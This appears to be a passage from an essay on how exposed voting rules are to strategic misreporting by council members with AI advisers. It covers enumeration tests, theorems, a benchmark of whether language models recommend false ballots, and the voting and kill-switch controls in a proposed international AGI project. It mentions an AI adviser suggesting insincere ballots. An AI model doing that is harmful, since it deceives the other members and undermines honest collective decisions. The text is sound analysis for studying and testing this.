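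| Rule | Profiles where somebody gains | False reports that pay | Profiles where the gain goes against a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one option | 36 (17%) | 96 | 0 |
| Borda count | 51 (24%) | 60 | 30 |
| Condorcet winner or current order | 24 (11%) | 36 | 12 |

The third rule offers the fewest opportunities for strategic voting, but half of them harm a majority. For example, in the council's first profile, Ana can create a cycle by swapping space and defence on her ballot. The AI then stays on medicine, her favourite, although Ben and Chen both prefer space. The first rule offers more opportunities, but none of them harms a majority. A designer who counted every opportunity equally would therefore choose the third rule, while one who cared mainly about the harmful ones would choose the first.

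These percentages are calculated as if all profiles were equally likely, but a real council should weight the profiles by what it knows of its members. If Ana, Ben and Chen are each equally likely to hold any of the three rankings in the earlier cycle, somebody can gain by voting strategically in 12 of the 27 possible profiles under the Borda count (44 per cent) and in 6 under each of the other rules (22 per cent). If instead nobody ranks space last, the third rule is manipulable in only 6 of 64 profiles, and in none if it rejects ballots that rank space last.

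Past ballots and minutes are the obvious source for such weights. But a member would also need a list of colleagues' likely rankings to work out which false ballot to cast, so the council should not leave that list with one member's staff.

Checking every profile is impractical for larger councils. Fifteen members ranking three options can produce about 470 billion profiles. If the rule treats members equally, only the number of members holding each ranking matters, which leaves 15,504 cases. With four options, about 15 billion cases remain even after this reduction, so it is easier to test a random sample. If 3,000 random profiles contain no gain, the designer can be about 95 per cent confident that gains occur in fewer than one profile in a thousand.

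The test is exact only when the designer can list every possible ballot. If members write comments that the AI turns into preferences, the designer can't list every possible comment. The designer can test many sample comments, but must repeat the tests whenever the AI changes.

### Pairs of members and changes of agenda

Two members together have 36 possible reports, 35 of them false, so testing all three pairs takes 216 × 3 × 35 = 22,680 look-ups. In a council of three, any two members can force any result under all three rules, so a pair can gain exactly when a majority prefers some other option to the winner. This happens in 36 profiles under the first rule, 21 under the Borda count and 12 under the third rule. All of these profiles already turned up in the single-member test.

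The pair test matters more for larger councils and for other rules. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment passes every single-member check but fails when two members agree to exaggerate together. Pritchard and Wilson's *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules* gives an algorithm that finds the smallest group able to manipulate a given vote on three options under the Borda count and similar scoring rules.

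To test changes of agenda, the designer can delete each losing option in turn and run the rule again. With three options, deleting one loser leaves a majority vote between the winner and the other loser. The result changes in the same 36, 21 and 12 profiles. The designer should also add near-copies of each option, because the Borda count handles them badly, and try every sequence if the council votes in rounds.

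### How rare opportunities can be

Kelly (1993), in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*, ran the single-member test on 50,000 rules for three members and three options, each built by picking a winner at random for each of the 216 profiles. On average, some member could gain in 204 profiles, and no rule in the sample had fewer than 184. Kelly also found that the Borda count is manipulable in only 51.

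The Borda count's advantage over other rules shrinks when it is compared only with sensible ones. With two members and three options there are 36 profiles, and a member can gain by voting insincerely under the Borda count in 14 of them, or 39 per cent. The average for random rules was 30.9 profiles, but it fell to 16.5 when Kelly kept only rules that never choose an option if both members prefer another. With a fourth option, the Borda count is manipulable in 348 of 576 profiles, or 60 per cent.

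The least manipulable rule that Kelly knew for three members and three options can be manipulated in only five profiles, but it adopts one particular member's favourite in almost every case. A low count of manipulable profiles is therefore not enough reason to choose a rule.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that at least one profile is manipulable, and later mathematicians asked whether there must be many. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) measured the chance that a randomly chosen member, in a random profile, would gain by replacing an honest ballot with a random one. For the three rules above, this chance is 2.5, 1.5 and 0.9 per cent. They proved that it cannot be negligible unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or almost never picks one of the three options.

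Closeness between two rules is measured by their distance, the share of results that would have to change to turn one into the other. The first rule would become Ana's dictatorship if 48 of its 216 results changed, so its distance is 48/216, or 22 per cent. The members' chances of succeeding with a random misreport add up to at least a constant times the square of the distance if the rule treats options equally. If it does not, they add up to at least a much smaller constant times the sixth power of the distance.

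*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) proved a similar result for four or more options, again for rules that treat options equally. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed that restriction. This matters for small councils because a rule that always returns one option often cannot treat both members and options equally. Mossel and Rácz cite the result that such a rule exists exactly when the number of options is not a sum of divisors, other than 1, of the number of members. Councils of three, nine or fifteen therefore cannot have such a rule for three options. Councils of five or seven can have one for three or four options, which is a small argument for those sizes.

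These theorems give almost no numerical information about how exposed a council is. For three members and three options, Mossel and Rácz's lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles is less than one in 10¹⁵⁰. The original theorem gives a much higher bound of about 0.5 per cent, because it guarantees at least one manipulable profile out of 216. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they sought only the general form of the result, which shows that manipulation does not become vanishingly rare as groups and lists of options grow.

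The theorems also assume that all profiles are equally likely. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such result could hold for every distribution, since members' preferences might fall only in profiles where nobody can gain by voting strategically. A council that knows its members well could in principle choose a rule for which this is true, but it would have to check again whenever a member left or a new kind of question came up.

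### Whether a false ballot is too hard to compute

*The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) suggested another defence. A voting rule that can be manipulated in theory might still be safe in practice if working out which false ballot to cast takes too long, much as a cipher is safe if nobody can break it in a reasonable time.

They first showed that many familiar rules lack this protection. A simple method finds a winning ballot whenever one exists under plurality voting, the Borda count and Copeland's method. The member puts the option they want first, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that would still score below it. In the earlier four-option Borda count, Ana and Chen give medicine 6 points, defence 4, space 2 and idle none. Ben puts defence first, giving it 7. Medicine in second place would reach 8, so he puts space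 there. Medicine in third place would tie at 7, so he puts idle there and medicine last, which is the false ballot he used.

The method fails for a variant of Copeland's rule that chess federations use to rank players, which breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each tied player has beaten. Under this variant, raising one option can indirectly help its rivals, so a member cannot fill the ballot one place at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a false ballot that works is NP-complete under this rule, so no known method is practical for every long list of options.

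They acknowledged that the proof covers only the worst cases, that good shortcuts might exist, and that with few options a member can try every ballot. Three options allow six ballots, five allow 120, and ten allow about 3.6 million, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds or minutes. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987) applies the same kind of argument to the authority that runs the vote, and finds that computational difficulty protects some voting rules and not others. With ten options, though, the authority has only 1,023 possible shortlists to try.

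Some later results show that manipulation can be hard to compute even with few options, but they offer little protection to a small council. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm found in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* that manipulation becomes hard at three, four or seven options, or never, depending on the rule. These results concern groups of voters who coordinate their ballots, and the difficulty grows with the size of the electorate. Two members choosing among three options have only 36 joint ballots to check.

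Experience with larger elections has not supported the hope that computational difficulty will prevent strategic voting either. Under the single transferable vote, of which instant runoff is the one-winner version, finding a false ballot that helps even one voter is NP-complete. But Toby Walsh showed in experiments that it is usually easy, and *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) concludes that computational difficulty is an ineffective barrier in many settings. A member with a superintelligent adviser would presumably have better shortcuts than Walsh's program. Fifteen options allow 1.3 trillion ballots, which might make exhaustive search impractical, but members would also struggle to rank that many options honestly.

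### Machines that learn to misreport

Not knowing the other ballots hinders strategic voters more than the difficulty of the calculation does. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in groups of 5 to 21 voters with three to six options, where the other voters were sincere. Each network knew its own voter's preferences and received one kind of partial information about the whole vote, such as the number of first places for each option or the winner of each head-to-head contest. The study compared each network's average gain with that of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot.

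Plurality voting and the Borda count were easy to exploit. Knowing who would win each head-to-head contest was enough, and knowing the exact margins helped little except against the Borda count and a rule that uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner. Instant runoff was hard for the networks to exploit, although an ideal manipulator gains more from it than from some other rules.

Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant of the eight rules. Minimax picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is narrowest. Split Cycle drops the narrowest majority in every cycle and picks whatever is then unbeaten. When the simulation placed voters and options on a two-dimensional map, where voters prefer nearby options, even the best networks could not gain by misreporting under either rule. Networks given only the names of the likely winners got 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's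 gain under instant runoff, but about zero under Minimax and Split Cycle.

How well these results apply to a council depends on how much members know about each other's rankings. In a council of three, a member may know the others' rankings after a year of meetings, and even in a council of fifteen, a member may know them if their AI has read the minutes of every meeting. The ideal manipulator is then the better comparison, and instant runoff loses much of its advantage. Minimax and Split Cycle keep more of theirs, but in a council of three, both methods and ranked pairs leave every cycle to the tie-breaking clause. Holliday and colleagues tested only one strategic voter at a time, and leave coalitions and groups in which everyone votes strategically to later work.

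Council members may use language models as advisers. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether such models can recognize when a false ballot would get them a better result. It has 600 elections with five voters and three, four or five options, spread across five voting rules. In each election, the model is given its own true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and returns a ballot. A program tries every possible ballot, as in the enumeration test, and finds that a false ballot would help the voter in 300 of the elections.

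The paper sets out a plan to collect 9,600 answers from four models but reports none. It gives baselines, the most useful of which is a voter who fills in a valid ballot at random. (This is not the random-ballot rule described earlier.) In the 300 elections where a gain was possible, the random voter achieved one 22 per cent of the time:

| Rule | Random voter gains, when a gain is possible |
|---|---|
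| Instant runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland's method | 21.7% |
| Approval voting | 18.7% |
| Borda count | 12.8% |

Instant runoff comes out worst here and the Borda count best, nearly the reverse of the neural-network results, because the two studies measure different things. When a false ballot can help under instant runoff, it is easy to find one by luck, but a voter who cannot see the other ballots has trouble telling when one can help. The random voter also voted insincerely in 93 per cent of the elections where no false ballot could help, so a member who guessed blindly would look dishonest without gaining much.

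A model that scored below 22 per cent would be a poor adviser to a member who wants to vote strategically, but a high score would show only that the model can do the arithmetic when it sees every ballot. The benchmark also varies the instructions, asking the model to vote sincerely, to get the best result it can, to remember the importance of honest voting, or to act as an expert in voting theory. A council could vary the instructions in the same way, using its own enumeration for the correct answers, to test whether its AI suggests a false ballot to a member who only asks how to vote.

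### An international board for AGI

The test can also be applied to a real proposal. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sketches a coalition of countries that would build AGI, and later superintelligence, together. The coalition is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation set up to run communications satellites. Forethought presents the proposal as tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

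The nine founding members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Voting power is based on shares in the project. The United States gets 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders get 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent goes to all countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train frontier models on their own, and the remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages to other countries and to companies.

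Most decisions need a simple majority of votes. The United States holds 52 per cent, so it wins every such vote whatever the others do, which makes it a dictator in the technical sense. This rule gets a perfect score on the enumeration test, as any dictatorship does.

A designer should therefore count how often each member's ballot can change the result, as well as the gains. On this board, only the United States can ever change the result of an ordinary decision, and it always can. The same count shows a milder imbalance in the council of three, where each member names one option and Ana breaks ties. When the other two members name different options, Ana can get any of the three options by naming it, while Ben or Chen in the same position can only choose between the two options already named.

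Forethought deliberately gives the United States this control, because it thinks the country would not join otherwise, and limits that control mainly on major decisions. These include the AI's basic goals, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Under the proposal, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the vote share.

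That omission matters because the treaty is unclear about which shares count. Companies can buy shares but get no votes. Countries that hold only a slice of the 10 per cent reserve may have no votes in practice either, since a country needs more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board. The American share of the votes that remain could be any of these:

| Shares that carry votes | American share of votes |
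|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% |
| All except the 10% reserve | 57.8% |
| All except the 23% for sale, because companies hold it or nobody has bought it yet | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% |

In the last two cases the United States has more than two thirds by itself. Under the treaty text, it could alone set the AI's goals, deploy it and amend the treaty. To prevent this, other countries need to buy only a little more than one percentage point of the shares for sale if the reserve votes, but more than eleven if it does not. A treaty could avoid the problem by measuring two thirds against all shares, whether or not they vote, and restoring the condition about founding members.

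With both conditions in force, the United States has a veto over major decisions, because the others never hold more than 48 per cent. Nakamura's theorem implies that majorities then cannot cycle. Deadlock is much more likely, since any four of the other eight founders can together block a major decision too. Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States could also block action against itself for breaking the rules.

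A member with a veto can also use it to bargain for a package of measures. Suppose the board is considering a clause that stops the AI from being loyal to any single country (an example from the draft treaty) and a proposal to deploy a model early. The clause is worth 1 to the United States and 5 to each of the other founders. Early deployment is worth 4 to the United States and −3 to each of the others. If everybody votes sincerely on each question, the clause passes and early deployment fails, which gives the United States 1 and the others 5 each. If the United States threatens to veto the clause unless the board adopts both together, and the others believe it, the package passes. The United States then gets 5 and the others 2 each. The United States would be misreporting its preferences by voting against a clause it wants, and a test that looked at one question at a time would miss this.

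The founders can also influence the outcome without voting. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the project's data centres, and would split the encrypted weights so that decrypting them requires two thirds of the founders to agree. A designer should add these actions to the list of possible reports. If each founder can use a kill switch alone, each can halt the AI whatever the vote, so the United States is no longer a dictator over whether it runs.
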